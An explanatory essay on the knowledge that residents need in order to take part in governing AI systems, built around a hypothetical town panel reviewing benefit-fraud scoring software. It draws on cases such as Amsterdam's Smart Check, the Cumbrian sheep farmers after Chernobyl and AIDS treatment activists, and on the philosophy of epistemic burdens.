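# The knowledge burden on community members who help govern AI, and its effect on their reasons to take part

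## Public participation in AI decisions and the knowledge it demands

Participatory governance of artificial intelligence (AI) gives people outside the organisation that builds or adopts an AI system a part in decisions about that system. These decisions range from which label fits a photograph in a dataset to whether a city should use the system at all. The organiser, which may be an agency, a company or a research team, sets up the process. Organisers run surveys, workshops and public hearings, and some convene a mini-public, which is a small group of residents, usually picked by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

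In *Democratizing AI*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Gilman reserves the term "participation" for measures that give the people a system is most likely to affect influence over its design and deployment, "including decision-making power". That definition excludes a technology company's advisory council.

Part of the disagreement comes from the field's mixed origins. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, traces current practice to three traditions that differ in who takes part. Participatory action research, which grew up in fields such as education and urban planning, starts with the people a policy affects most directly. Participatory design came out of the Scandinavian labour movements of the 1970s and now mostly involves users of a product. Deliberative democracy uses a random sample of the general public, balanced by demographic group. Who is invited affects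 what participants know when they arrive. Someone who has lived under a system has experience of it and something to gain or lose from the decision. A person picked at random may have neither, and Young worries that such samples dilute the concerns of the people most affected.

There are now many documented examples of public participation in AI decisions. According to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), the organisation published a case book in mid-2026 with over 80 case studies of participatory practice around AI. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) offers an atlas of such initiatives as an inventory that others can update and contest.

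### Why people want it

The most practical reason for public participation is to catch harm early. Gilman describes a worker who lost his job in the pandemic and had to prove his identity through a state website. The site did not fully work on a smartphone, which was his only way to get online. Testing with people like him would have exposed the fault. In another of her cases, a Brooklyn landlord announced in 2019 that facial recognition would replace the tenants' keys. The tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. Talking with the tenants earlier might have stopped it with much less trouble and expense for everyone.

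Gilman also expects participation to make officials more accountable and decisions more legitimate, since people trust processes they understand and can influence. Davies makes a similar case for international governance in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper published around the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The paper warns that AI policy made without the people it affects will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash.

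Much of the evidence for these benefits comes from outside AI. Gilman relies on American environmental law, which since 1969 has required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects with public input. She cites a National Academies review that found participation "associated with better results" on average. Participation may not have caused those results, and the review concerns environmental decisions, where the public has had decades to learn the process.

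The record in AI is weaker so far. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined twenty-two documents on a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and Oakland's surveillance ordinance. They describe a recurring pattern in which agencies record what communities tell them and then deploy the systems largely unchanged, though Oakland is a partial exception. They also cite a survey of more than 80 papers, by Delgado and colleagues, in which most projects only consulted people and gave them no power over the decision. A resident deciding whether to spend several evenings studying an AI system therefore has some reason to ask whether the effort will affect what is decided.

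### Three kinds of participation

How much participants need to learn depends on what the organiser wants from them. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) sorts participation in AI into three overlapping kinds by purpose. It does not state how much knowledge each kind requires, but readers can roughly infer this from the roles, scope and duration it describes.

The first kind of participation is meant to improve a system's performance. People label, enter or clean data, usually in small tasks that the developer has already defined. Birhane and colleagues mention ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, for which researchers used over 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to help filter some 14 million images. Such workers need the instructions and whatever ordinary knowledge the task draws on. Some tasks require rarer knowledge, as when one research team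 hired young people who had formerly been in gangs to interpret Twitter posts that outsiders would misread. But these participants already had the knowledge they needed. They had little to learn, partly because developers often tell participants nothing about the larger system, and people who label data may never find out how developers use their labels.

In the second kind, the organiser wants to improve the design process. Examples are focus groups, user studies and co-design workshops, which last from one session to a short series. Participants must know their own needs and understand enough of the proposed design to say where it would fail them. They can argue about features and sometimes about goals, but not about whether the product should exist, so they do not need to know the alternatives to it.

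The third kind, participation for collective exploration, starts from a community's own needs and aims. Members take part in every decision, from defining the problem to collecting data and building the tool, and they may decide they don't want a tool at all. Birhane and colleagues find this kind rare in AI, slow, and expensive. One of their examples is a project in which Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over 10 days in 2018. The community then declined to share the recordings, reasoning that outside companies would use them to shape the future of the language. People needed only to speak Māori to make the recordings, but to decide who should have them, they also had to understand what a company can build from such data and who would profit.

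In a second example, a network of more than 400 people working on machine translation for African languages set no entry requirements. Participants moved between speaking, annotating, evaluating and building models, so they did much of their learning within the project. The group produced 46 translation benchmarks covering 39 African languages.

Across the three kinds, people need to know more when they are free to settle more questions. An organiser can easily reduce this burden by letting participants settle fewer questions, but this also reduces their power.

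### A town panel

In a hypothetical town, 10,000 people claim benefits. The benefits office uses software to score each claim for fraud, and asks a panel of 25 residents whether to keep using it.

The panel does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. It considers whether the system should exist, a question that normally only collective exploration leaves open. But the office chose that question, as a product designer would in a workshop. The residents therefore face the larger demand for knowledge but cannot set their own pace or ask a different question.

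Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. In late 2021, city staff presented the project to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the presentation covered the algorithm's purpose, the data and variables it used, the bias analysis and the effect on how staff worked. The developers found it hard to explain all this clearly.

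Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that one council member, a campaigner for welfare recipients since the 1970s, asked a simpler question: "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" It says two further meetings failed to persuade the group. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Some of its objections concerned technical details, such as using year of birth as a sign of risk. Others were value judgements. The council thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and other variables but went ahead with a pilot in 2023. It abandoned the project that November because it could not be certain of preventing discrimination.

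So people without technical training can reach a considered view of a scoring system and find specific faults in it. But this was a standing body that included experienced advocates, and it spent about six months on the matter. Twenty-five residents picked by lot would start with less experience.

### The argument about expertise and incentives

Birhane and colleagues devote one paragraph, headed "Expertise and Incentives", to how such demands affect the people who face them. The argument has five steps.

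1. Participation should spread knowledge about technical systems and their effects, and this takes both the technical knowledge of experts and the local knowledge of communities.
2. Everyone involved carries an epistemic burden, because each must gather enough information to reason, ask questions, act or decide.
3. Since the need to learn does not end, participation has to happen at different times, over different durations and with different groups.
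4. The burden can distort the incentives that people have to take part, and this affects the whole process.
5. Organisers therefore cannot rely on simple assumptions about why people engage.

Technical knowledge here means knowing how a system works, how it errs and what the alternatives are. Local knowledge is what a person learns about a place or group by living or working in it. In the town, a data scientist might know how often the software flags honest claims but not that half a street shares one surname and one letterbox, while a claimant might know about the letterbox but nothing about error rates. The second step therefore applies to everyone. Organisers easily forget that the experts also have to learn when they plan a briefing for the public.

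Writers differ over how much technical knowledge residents need. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes meaningful participation as a ladder that people must climb in order, from being informed to consent and agency. It also holds that most people lack the technical knowledge that makes informed judgement easier. Gilman replies in effect that nobody needs to know how to build an algorithm to have an opinion on how automated systems should affect their lives. But she also wants training and technical advisers for communities, so the two positions are closer than they look. The town's question covers both whether software should ever score the poor for fraud, which takes little technical knowledge to judge, and whether this software does the job better than the caseworkers did, which takes a good deal more.

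*AI Literacy* (2026) includes civic knowledge in what participants need: how the law regulates AI, whose interests shape it, and how a person can take part in governing it. Without this knowledge, a panel member who understands the software perfectly can still waste effort by addressing the wrong committee.

The two works cited here for "epistemic burden" use the phrase in different senses. Scheall and Crutchfield, in *The Priority of the Epistemic*, mean a gap in knowledge, whereas Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021), in *Getting Ourselves Together*, mean work, chiefly the work of educating others that privileged groups demand of disadvantaged ones. It is clearest to keep the phrase for the gap, meaning all the facts and skills that a person needs to reach a given goal deliberately but does not yet have. The work of explaining, documenting and proving to others what one already knows can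 then be called epistemic labour. A claimant on the panel could easily face both if she has to learn statistics and also explain her own life to others.

Epistemic cost, a third concept, is the time, money and effort that go into reducing the burden. A clear briefing lowers the cost even when the amount to learn stays the same, but someone has to pay for the briefing. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, argues that policymakers must devote time and effort to giving citizens the information they need to comment. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities must budget for participation rather than treat it as a volunteer add-on.

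The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. Birhane and colleagues never define "distorted" and cite nothing for the effect on incentives, and none of their case studies measures why anyone joined or stayed away. They claim only that incentives "can become" distorted. The claim becomes testable if a distorted incentive is defined as a reason to join, abstain or favour an option that comes from the difficulty of learning and not from the person's stake or values. This definition can be applied by asking whether the person would still have that reason if they already knew everything relevant.

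Three residents of the town illustrate how the difficulty of the subject could distort people's reasons. A claimant whom a wrong score could leave without money for weeks declines the invitation because the briefing pack is so thick. Another resident accepts because she expects the pack to deter her neighbours and leave her with more say. A third joins out of civic duty but votes to keep the software because he cannot work out what the office would do without it. Each of these reasons would disappear if the residents could gain the knowledge without effort. Someone who joins because AI interests him may have an unusual motive, but it is not distorted, because the difficulty of the subject did not produce it.

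The last step would be true even if the fourth were false. People join panels for money, out of anger or for company, so an organiser who assumes a single motive will be wrong whether or not the learning puts anyone off. But if difficulty does keep people away, as the fourth step claims, the benefits office will also mistake refusals for a lack of interest, most often among people who find the learning hardest. Birhane and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that invitations to participate typically miss the worst-off, including people with low literacy or no time to look for such opportunities. In a town deciding about benefit claims, many of those people will be claimants.

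## What participants have to learn before they can judge an AI system

Before a resident on the town's panel can say whether the benefits office should keep its fraud software, she needs answers to six questions.

- What does the software predict, and from what data? If its developers trained it on past investigations, it predicts which claims resemble those that investigators once marked as fraud. That record leaves out any fraud that nobody found, and it may include honest mistakes.
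- How often is it wrong, and in which direction? A missed fraud costs the town money, while a false flag can cost an honest household its rent.
- What would the office do without it? It could return to caseworkers' judgement, check claims at random or apply a few simple rules.
- What do the law and the contract allow? The panel may want claimants to have a right of appeal to a human being, or the office to end the contract early. The law or the contract may already require these things or rule them out.
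- Who will receive the panel's advice, by what date, and do they have to answer it?
- How does the system treat residents whose lives are unlike hers?

General familiarity with AI does little to help people answer these questions. In March 2026, 45% of American adults felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Someone in that group may use a chatbot every day without knowing what a benefits office does with a risk score. Most of the questions are about administration, law and other people's lives, and a patient official could answer them in plain language. The question about errors is harder because the usual way of reporting errors misleads people who have not seen it before.

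### Reading the error rates

Suppose that 2% of the town's 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The software's vendor reports that the software catches 80% of fraudulent claims and flags 10% of honest ones. A resident could easily conclude that a flagged claim is probably fraudulent.

To check, she has to turn the percentages into numbers of claims. The software catches 80% of the 200 fraudulent claims, which is 160, and flags 10% of the 9,800 honest claims, which is 980.

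| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 flags, 160 (14%) are correct, so six out of seven flagged people have done nothing wrong. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces more flags than all the fraudulent claims do. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same software would produce 1,600 correct flags and 800 false ones, and two-thirds of its flags would be right. A figure from another city is therefore a poor guide unless fraud is about as common there.

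The panel also can't tell from the 14% alone whether the software is any good. If the office picked 1,140 claims at random, it would expect to find about 23 frauds, so the software finds seven times as many with the same number of checks. To judge whether it does better than the caseworkers did, the panel needs to know how many frauds they used to find and how many honest people they investigated. This is the most important comparison, and the panel can't make it if the office never kept those counts.

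### What the figures leave out

The table doesn't show what happens to people after they are flagged. The 980 false flags are a nuisance if each leads to a phone call, but if each stops payments for three weeks, 980 households are left without money. A claimant who has been investigated knows which of these happens, and may know that the official description differs from what happens in practice.

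Averages also hide differences between groups. Say that 1,000 of the honest claimants have irregular incomes, from casual shifts or seasonal work, and that the software flags 400 of them because their earnings vary. It flags 580 of the other 8,800. The overall rate is still 10%, but it is 40% for the first group and under 7% for everyone else. A data scientist could find this in an afternoon if someone suggested where to look. That suggestion would probably come from a person who works such shifts, or from an adviser who has helped shift workers with their appeals. Neither of them can do the count, since only the office has the records.

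The best-known case of experts ignoring such knowledge involved sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne (1992) interviewed hill farmers there about the scientific advice they received after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In May 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium down on the British uplands. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas. The ban was supposed to last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. Some 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions years later.

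The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. But the fells have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so grass took it up, sheep ate the grass, and the cycle repeated. The scientists took about two years to discover this technical error.

Scientists and officials made other errors that any hill farmer could have corrected. Scientists wanted to test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite on the ground would keep caesium out of the sheep, so they fenced flocks into small plots. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead and later quietly abandoned it for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys, but there was so little of it that the flocks would have stripped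 it in days.

The farmers knew less about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, the nuclear complex nearby, and one pointed out that steam from its cooling towers hit the fells just where the readings were highest. Scientists answered that the mix of isotopes showed the caesium was from Chernobyl. They later conceded that only about half of it was, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. So the farmers had reason to doubt the official account, but their own explanation was partly guesswork. Wynne found them blunt in disputing the farming advice but reserved about the science, which roughly matches what they were in a position to know.

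Hill farming is a specialist trade that people learn over a lifetime, and few panel members will know anything as thoroughly. Collins and Evans re-examined the Cumbrian case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* as part of their argument that expertise and political rights are separate grounds for a say in technical decisions. On this view, a claimant with no special knowledge of the system can still have a right to be heard because it affects her. But an organiser who needs local knowledge has to look for the people who have it.

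### Learning the experts' subject

Some groups have gone much further and learned the science. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes American activists who set out in the 1980s to change how researchers tested AIDS drugs. They went to scientific conferences, read research protocols and took lessons from sympathetic professionals. They usually began with the plan for one trial that patients had been asked to join, then studied how the drug worked, the biology behind it and the agencies that ran the testing.

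Mark Harrington, a leading activist in New York, had studied German art and film. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. Brenda Lein in San Francisco took home a foot-high stack of papers about a single substance and read it about ten times before the language began to make sense. One virologist recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers was bad enough to get a medical student punished, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

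The activists combined this learning with what they already knew about how patients behave. Researchers wanted uniform groups of subjects to get clean results, so they often excluded people who had taken other medicines. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not enter a trial because he had already tried another drug for it. "You only get to be a pure subject once," he said. The activists pointed out that desperate patients were lying to get into trials and breaking the rules once enrolled, so strict rules were producing messy data. Some doctors and statisticians had long argued for trials closer to ordinary medical practice, and the activists took their side. They helped win broader entry criteria, more varied groups of subjects and permission to take other medicines during a trial. They also gained voting seats on the committees that oversaw publicly funded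 AIDS drug research.

People without scientific training can evidently learn a technical field well enough to improve it, but the conditions in this case were unusual. The activists were fighting for their own lives or their friends' lives, worked at it for years, and could bring more than a thousand demonstrators to an agency. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and the movement included doctors and scientists.

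Their learning also divided the movement. Epstein describes a gap between "lay expert" activists, who sat on committees, and "lay lay" activists, who did not. Some activists who had attacked strict trials came to support them as they absorbed the researchers' way of thinking, and others accused these activists of losing touch with the people they spoke for. These tensions, and resentment that white men had better access to officials, contributed to formal splits in several cities. Epstein saw little or no sign that the insiders had sold out in any fundamental sense, but their knowledge had made them less like the people they represented. If three members of a 25-person panel master the statistics, the other 22 have to decide whether to trust them, just as they had to decide whether to trust the official experts.

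### What citizens' juries and polls have measured

Panel members have only days to learn, while the activists had years. The closest test of what people can do in that time is a pair of citizens' juries, a form of mini-public, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report on both in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500 plus £25 for expenses. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England, and screened out anyone with substantial knowledge of the subject. Jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses and worked in small groups.

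The jurors chose between three imaginary systems in each of four settings. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B matched the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert and explained nothing. The table shows the votes of all 36 jurors.

| Setting | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
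| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy to explanations, reasoning that a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis or a kidney that her body will not reject. In other cases they put more weight on explanations, because a rejected applicant or an offender could use one to do better next time and because explanations make bias easier to spot. They also made some perceptive points, noticing, for example, that records of past transplants contain little information about patients who were too ill to receive one but might have benefited.

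The jurors could reason about a technical choice and give different answers when the circumstances differed. It is harder to say how much they had learned, because the researchers gathered votes, written reasons, transcripts and field notes but list no test of knowledge. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, where Manchester split evenly between the systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. Differences in the witnesses may explain part of the contrast between medicine and the other settings. In the medical cases jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients, while in the others they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff.

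A larger problem was that the jurors were taught on the assumption, which van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge, that accuracy and explanation trade off, although a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey on the same choice, likewise had respondents read beforehand that more accurate AI is often less explainable. People who learn a subject from the organisers also learn the organisers' assumptions, so a juror could absorb everything she heard and still not know that she might be able to have both accuracy and explanation in the system in front of her.

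A Norwegian experiment, run as a deliberative poll, came closer to measuring learning. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss the subject, question experts and then answer the survey again. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. According to Arnesen's policy brief *Enhancing public sector AI*, the researchers drew 207 residents from the national population register and assigned them to discuss either carbon capture or AI in public services. The AI group considered whether software should help predict the length of sick leave, place refugees in municipalities and inform parole decisions. After a five-hour online event, they reported a significant increase in their knowledge of AI compared with the control group. They also became more favourable to its use in these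 decisions.

The comparison group makes it likely that the event caused the change. But participants rated their own knowledge, and a person can feel better informed after five hours of discussion without being able to say how many of 1,140 flags are false. It is unclear whether people became more positive about AI because they understood it better or because the discussion made it seem less strange. Asking a few factual questions before and after the event would help to separate these explanations.

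More recent deliberations do little to fill this gap. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on predictive systems that make decisions about consumers. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which is a good design for measuring learning, but its account gives no knowledge scores. The lab has also run an industry-wide forum on AI agents with people in the United States and India, in partnership with companies including Meta and Microsoft. Its announcement describes who took part but not how much they learned.

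### Leaving the means to experts

Perhaps residents don't need most of this knowledge. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has argued for a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and leave experts and officials to work out the means. Nobody can master every policy field, and people already rely on doctors and engineers whose work they can't check. In the town, the panel would say how much it cares about stopping fraud and about sparing honest claimants, and the specialists would find the system that best served those aims.

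The panel does not need to know how developers train a model or which programming tools they used, but many technical settings involve a choice of aims. Suppose the office can set the software to flag fewer claims, so that it catches 60% of fraud and flags 5% of honest claims. It would then find 120 frauds and flag 490 honest people. The original setting finds 40 more frauds but flags 490 more honest people, about 12 for each extra fraud. Whether that is justified depends on how bad it is to investigate an innocent person, and engineers have no special knowledge of that. An instruction to "reduce fraud while treating claimants fairly" fits either setting.

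A defender of the division could answer that how many false flags to accept for each fraud caught is itself a question of aims, so experts should return it to citizens. That seems right, but experts then have to recognise such a choice when they meet it. The AIDS researchers who excluded patients like Sutton thought of this as sound method, and activists had to point out that it also decided who could get a promising drug. Citizens also have to understand the figures well enough to choose. The jurors in Manchester and Coventry worked out how they wanted to weigh accuracy against explanation once they knew what was at stake in each setting, so they had no fixed ranking beforehand that someone could have applied for them.

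The division of labour also needs experts who pursue the aims they are given. Herzog (2022), in *Citizen knowledge*, describes how the tobacco industry sought out the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer and paid them generously, sometimes choosing eminent people from unrelated fields. Leaving the means to whichever expert sounded authoritative would have served the public badly. In the town, the people who know the software best work for the company that sells it. Residents need to know who pays these experts, what an independent specialist thinks and where the two disagree, but they don't need to know the software as well as the experts do.

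The panel can therefore leave the engineering to others, but it still has to understand what each option would do and to whom. In the 1920s, John Dewey similarly thought that most people need not investigate for themselves, so long as they can judge how the findings bear on their common concerns.

### What study cannot supply

Even this smaller list may include things that participants can't learn by reading. Ajmani and colleagues define an informed person as one with enough "information and understanding" to decide whether to take part. Study improves understanding, and a good briefing or an AI assistant can make it quicker, but none of these helps if someone is withholding the information.

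The panel might ask how often the software flags people with irregular incomes, and the company might refuse to release the figure because it is a trade secret. The question is easy to understand, and the answer is a single percentage. Another ten evenings of studying statistics would not help the panel get it. A contract clause requiring disclosure, a legal right to the information or an official willing to insist on its release would help.

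Opacity is a different obstacle, which arises because some models, especially those built by deep learning, are so complex that their developers can't say exactly how they reached a particular decision. An explanation can also be partial. In van der Veer and colleagues' System B, people know which variables affect the decision but not how. If the town's software is opaque, the data scientist is in much the same position as the claimant. But opacity hides less than secrecy can. If the office checks enough claims to learn which were honest, it can still count how many honest people an opaque system flags and break the count down by income or neighbourhood.

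That includes some claims that the software passed. If investigators look only at flagged claims, nobody will learn how many frauds it missed, so the office won't be able to disclose that number even if it wants to. The 80% in the company's report will then rest on a test done somewhere else.

An outsider may be unable to tell whether an organisation is withholding information or never collected it. The Cumbrian farmers wanted to test the agriculture ministry's statement that there had been no significant contamination before Chernobyl, so they asked how much caesium there had been on the fell tops. The ministry referred them first to a document with data only from after the accident, then to earlier measurements from the coastal lowlands, which did not answer the question. Wynne recounts that the farmers concluded the ministry was either concealing the figures or had never taken any, and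 they thought badly of it in both cases.

The town's panel can avoid some of this by asking the office to say, for each of the panel's unanswered questions, whether it has the answer but isn't allowed to share it, could find out with more work, or has no way of knowing. The panel can then ask for a document or a count, or account for the gap in its advice, for instance by recommending that the office not renew the contract until it has audited a random sample of claims. Without that sorting, a resident who can't find the answer in her briefing pack may well assume she hasn't read it carefully enough.

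## How missing knowledge narrows the options people consider

Missing knowledge can keep a resident from realizing that there is a question to look up in her briefing pack. If nobody on the town's panel knows that the office can adjust how many claims the software flags, nobody will suggest doing so. The panel may then spend all its time deciding whether to keep the software as it is or get rid of it.

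Scheall and Crutchfield's general theory of this effect may explain how the burden can distort incentives, as Birhane and colleagues claim. Scheall and Crutchfield wrote about policymakers, medical decisions and moral choices, not about panels on AI, so this report's applications of their theory to the town are reconstructions.

### What counts as an epistemic burden

Scheall, in *Ignorance and the Incentive Structure confronting Policymakers*, defines an epistemic burden as what a person still has to learn to reach a goal deliberately, that is, through actions aimed at the goal and not by luck. The learning may include skills that people can't put into words.

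The knowledge burden therefore depends on the person and their goal. A claimant who wants to find out whether the software treats shift workers unfairly has to learn a lot of statistics, but she needs to learn almost nothing if she only wants to tell the panel what happened when the office stopped her payments.

The burden also includes knowledge that people don't realize they lack. A resident may know that she needs to look up the rate of false flags but not suspect that the vendor measured it in another city, so she can't plan to ask about that.

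Scheall distinguishes the burden from the effort needed to overcome it by comparing the burden to the height of a mountain. The height is the same whichever path a climber takes, but a winding path takes more effort.

Scheall and Crutchfield (2025), in *The misplaced, if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions*, distinguish several kinds of ignorance. A person may not know that a goal exists, that anything would bring it about, or how to bring it about themselves. For example, one resident may never have heard of an independent audit. Another may know about audits but not whether the contract permits one, and a third may know that it does but not whom to ask.

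### How ignorance filters options

On this theory, people's lack of knowledge narrows and ranks their options before they weigh them by morality, money or anything else. Options that seem impossible to learn usually don't occur to them at all. Those that seem hard to learn do occur to them, but rank lower than they otherwise would. Most of this happens before conscious thought.

Crutchfield and Scheall, in *Epistemic Burdens and the Incentives of Surrogate Decision-makers*, use flour, water, salt and yeast to illustrate how missing knowledge can keep an option from coming to mind. A baker who sees these ingredients on a table may think of making a loaf, but the idea never occurs to someone who knows nothing about baking. The choice between learning French and learning Russian illustrates how missing knowledge can also affect which option people pick from those they do consider. Someone who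 knows they could learn either may pick French because it looks easier.

Russian is equally hard to learn whether or not French is offered, but its ranking depends on the alternative. An organiser could therefore lower an option's place in the panel's ranking just by explaining a rival option better.

All of this holds only "other things equal". Someone whose job depends on speaking Russian will probably learn it. When options also differ in other ways, Crutchfield and Scheall say, the burden may or may not be decisive.

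The filter would produce distorted incentives in the sense defined earlier, since its effects would disappear if knowledge took no effort to acquire. But these effects would be hard to detect by asking residents, because someone who never thought of a redesign can honestly say that difficulty didn't affect her vote.

### The argument from introspection

Scheall and Crutchfield offer two arguments for the theory. The simpler one appeals to what people notice about their own choices:

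1. People never consciously consider everything they could attempt in a situation.
2. When they look inward, they find that the missing options are ones they think they could not carry out or learn, and that less familiar options start lower in the ranking.
3. Something must have sorted the options before conscious thought began, and ignorance is the best explanation.
4. What people know therefore affects their choices before their values do.

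The standard example is that nobody planning a trip across the country considers flying like a bird. One objection is that people can't fly, however much they know. Scheall and Crutchfield count such incapacities as part of ignorance, which keeps the example consistent with their theory but makes the theory partly about ability in general. In the town, the difference between ignorance and inability affects what would help the panel. If the contract forbids changes to the software, a better briefing won't help, and the panel needs a new contract.

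People may instead sort options by effort or sacrifice. In *Ignorance and Moral Judgment* (2023), Crutchfield, Scheall and three colleagues imagine creatures that evolved to sort this way, and reply that the creatures would still have to know how much effort or sacrifice each option required. That seems right, but it proves only that sorting takes some knowledge, not that people sort options by how much knowledge they lack. For example, a resident might rank a redesign low because she knows it would take two years.

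Introspection is also weak evidence for this claim. If the sorting happens before conscious thought, people can observe the options that remain but not the sorting itself.

### The argument from "ought implies can"

The other argument starts from a principle that many moral philosophers accept, that people have an obligation to do something only if they can do it. In its original form it runs as follows:

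1. If a person ought to do something, they can do it.
2. "Can" must mean "can deliberately", because "can, with luck" would rule out almost nothing.
3. A person can do something deliberately only if they know enough to do it or can learn.
4. So people have obligations only where they know enough or can learn.

Crutchfield and Scheall imagine a swimmer surrounded by sharks and a bystander on a ship with an inflatable lifeboat. The lifeboat's instructions are in Sanskrit, which the bystander can't read. They conclude that the bystander has no obligation to save the swimmer, because nobody can learn Sanskrit in the time available.

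In their 2025 paper, Scheall and Crutchfield replace this argument with a broader one. They now hold that "can" always refers to knowledge, since what people can do depends on what they know of and know how to do. The conclusion then follows even if the link between "ought" and "can" is weaker than strict implication. They accept that the argument fails if there is no link, which would leave only introspection to support the conclusion.

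Scheall and Crutchfield also consider a counterexample. People sometimes say that a person *ought to have known* something, which seems to put an obligation before the knowledge. They answer that the obligation disappears if the person could not have set out to learn it. They report that participants in their later experiments, described in an unpublished manuscript, also tended to withhold such judgements about people who had no way of learning. By this reasoning, a panel member ought to read her briefing pack, but nobody should blame her for not knowing a figure that the company keeps secret.

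The 2025 paper argues more generally that people's obligations are limited by what they know. A person who can't do something has no duty to do it, but that inability doesn't create a duty to refrain either. A resident who can't judge a redesign therefore has no obligation to vote against it. Experts who know the limits of their knowledge may have a duty to disclose them, so a data scientist who never tested the software on people with irregular incomes should tell the panel before it votes.

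*Political Epistemology, Scheall and Transition Problems* (Schliesser, 2021) objects that many political aims are not obligations. A politician who wants public money for his own district isn't trying to do his duty, so a principle about duties can't explain how ignorance affects him. Schliesser accepts that ignorance may still limit the politician in practice, as a shortage of money would.

Applying this argument to the panel leaves a similar gap. Even a sound version of the argument, which is about what people have a duty to do, would not prove the psychological claim that missing knowledge filters which options occur to them. A resident could easily think of a redesign that she has no duty to pursue and no idea how to carry out.

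### Deciding for other people

Someone who decides for another person has more to learn than someone who decides for herself. A person usually knows whether she wants coffee, but has to ask whether her friend does. Crutchfield and Scheall discuss relatives and doctors who choose treatment for patients unable to choose for themselves. These surrogates must find out what the patient values, what those values imply in the present situation, and what each treatment involves.

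This extra burden can push surrogates towards whichever option they understand best. In one example, a doctor must decide for a dying patient with no known relatives. Doctors often assume that such a patient wants to go on living, so the doctor needs evidence to choose comfort care, but not to continue aggressive treatment. When a friend reveals that the patient valued independence above everything, comfort care becomes easier to choose, although the medical facts haven't changed.

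A resident who speaks for a neighbourhood has to learn about the software, what several hundred neighbours think of it, and what their views imply for decisions such as the number of flags. If that is too much, she may fall back on her own preference or on whatever the office already does.

A representative's neighbours may also give her a task that nobody could carry out. Crutchfield and Scheall describe a patient who wanted doctors to restart her heart if it stopped but never to put a breathing tube down her throat, although restarting a heart often requires the tube. Neighbours create the same kind of conflict when they want the office to catch every fraud and never to suspect an honest person. A person can usually settle a conflict between her own wishes by thinking about which matters more to her, but a representative can't do that for other people.

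Written instructions make it easier to decide on someone else's behalf, but they can be out of date. A surrogate needs little knowledge to follow a patient's written directive, but much more to check a relative's claim that the patient had changed her mind. A resident with a two-year-old petition has the same reason to rely on it, since finding out whether the signers still agree with it would take more knowledge.

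The comparison fails in an important way because the neighbours are conscious. The resident can knock on doors or call a meeting, so she could often get the knowledge she lacks if she had the time. The comparison also applies less to panels whose members speak only for themselves. But organisers who introduce a single claimant as speaking for all claimants are asking her to know what thousands of people want.

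### Why organisers may prefer what they know how to run

Scheall first developed the theory for policymakers. To keep the argument simple, he assumes that they know exactly what the public wants but may not know how to achieve it. Other things equal, even a well-meaning policymaker will drift towards goals he knows how to reach, perhaps while pretending to pursue the others. Scheall prefers to assume that "all men are ignoramuses and, because of this, sometimes knaves too", whereas David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to suppose that every man was a knave.

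People who organise participation are a kind of policymaker. A benefits office that has run consultations for twenty years knows how to post a survey, book a hall and summarise the replies, but it may never have let residents define the problem or share control of a contract. Scheall's account implies that the office will tend to choose the survey, even if its staff sincerely want residents to have more power.

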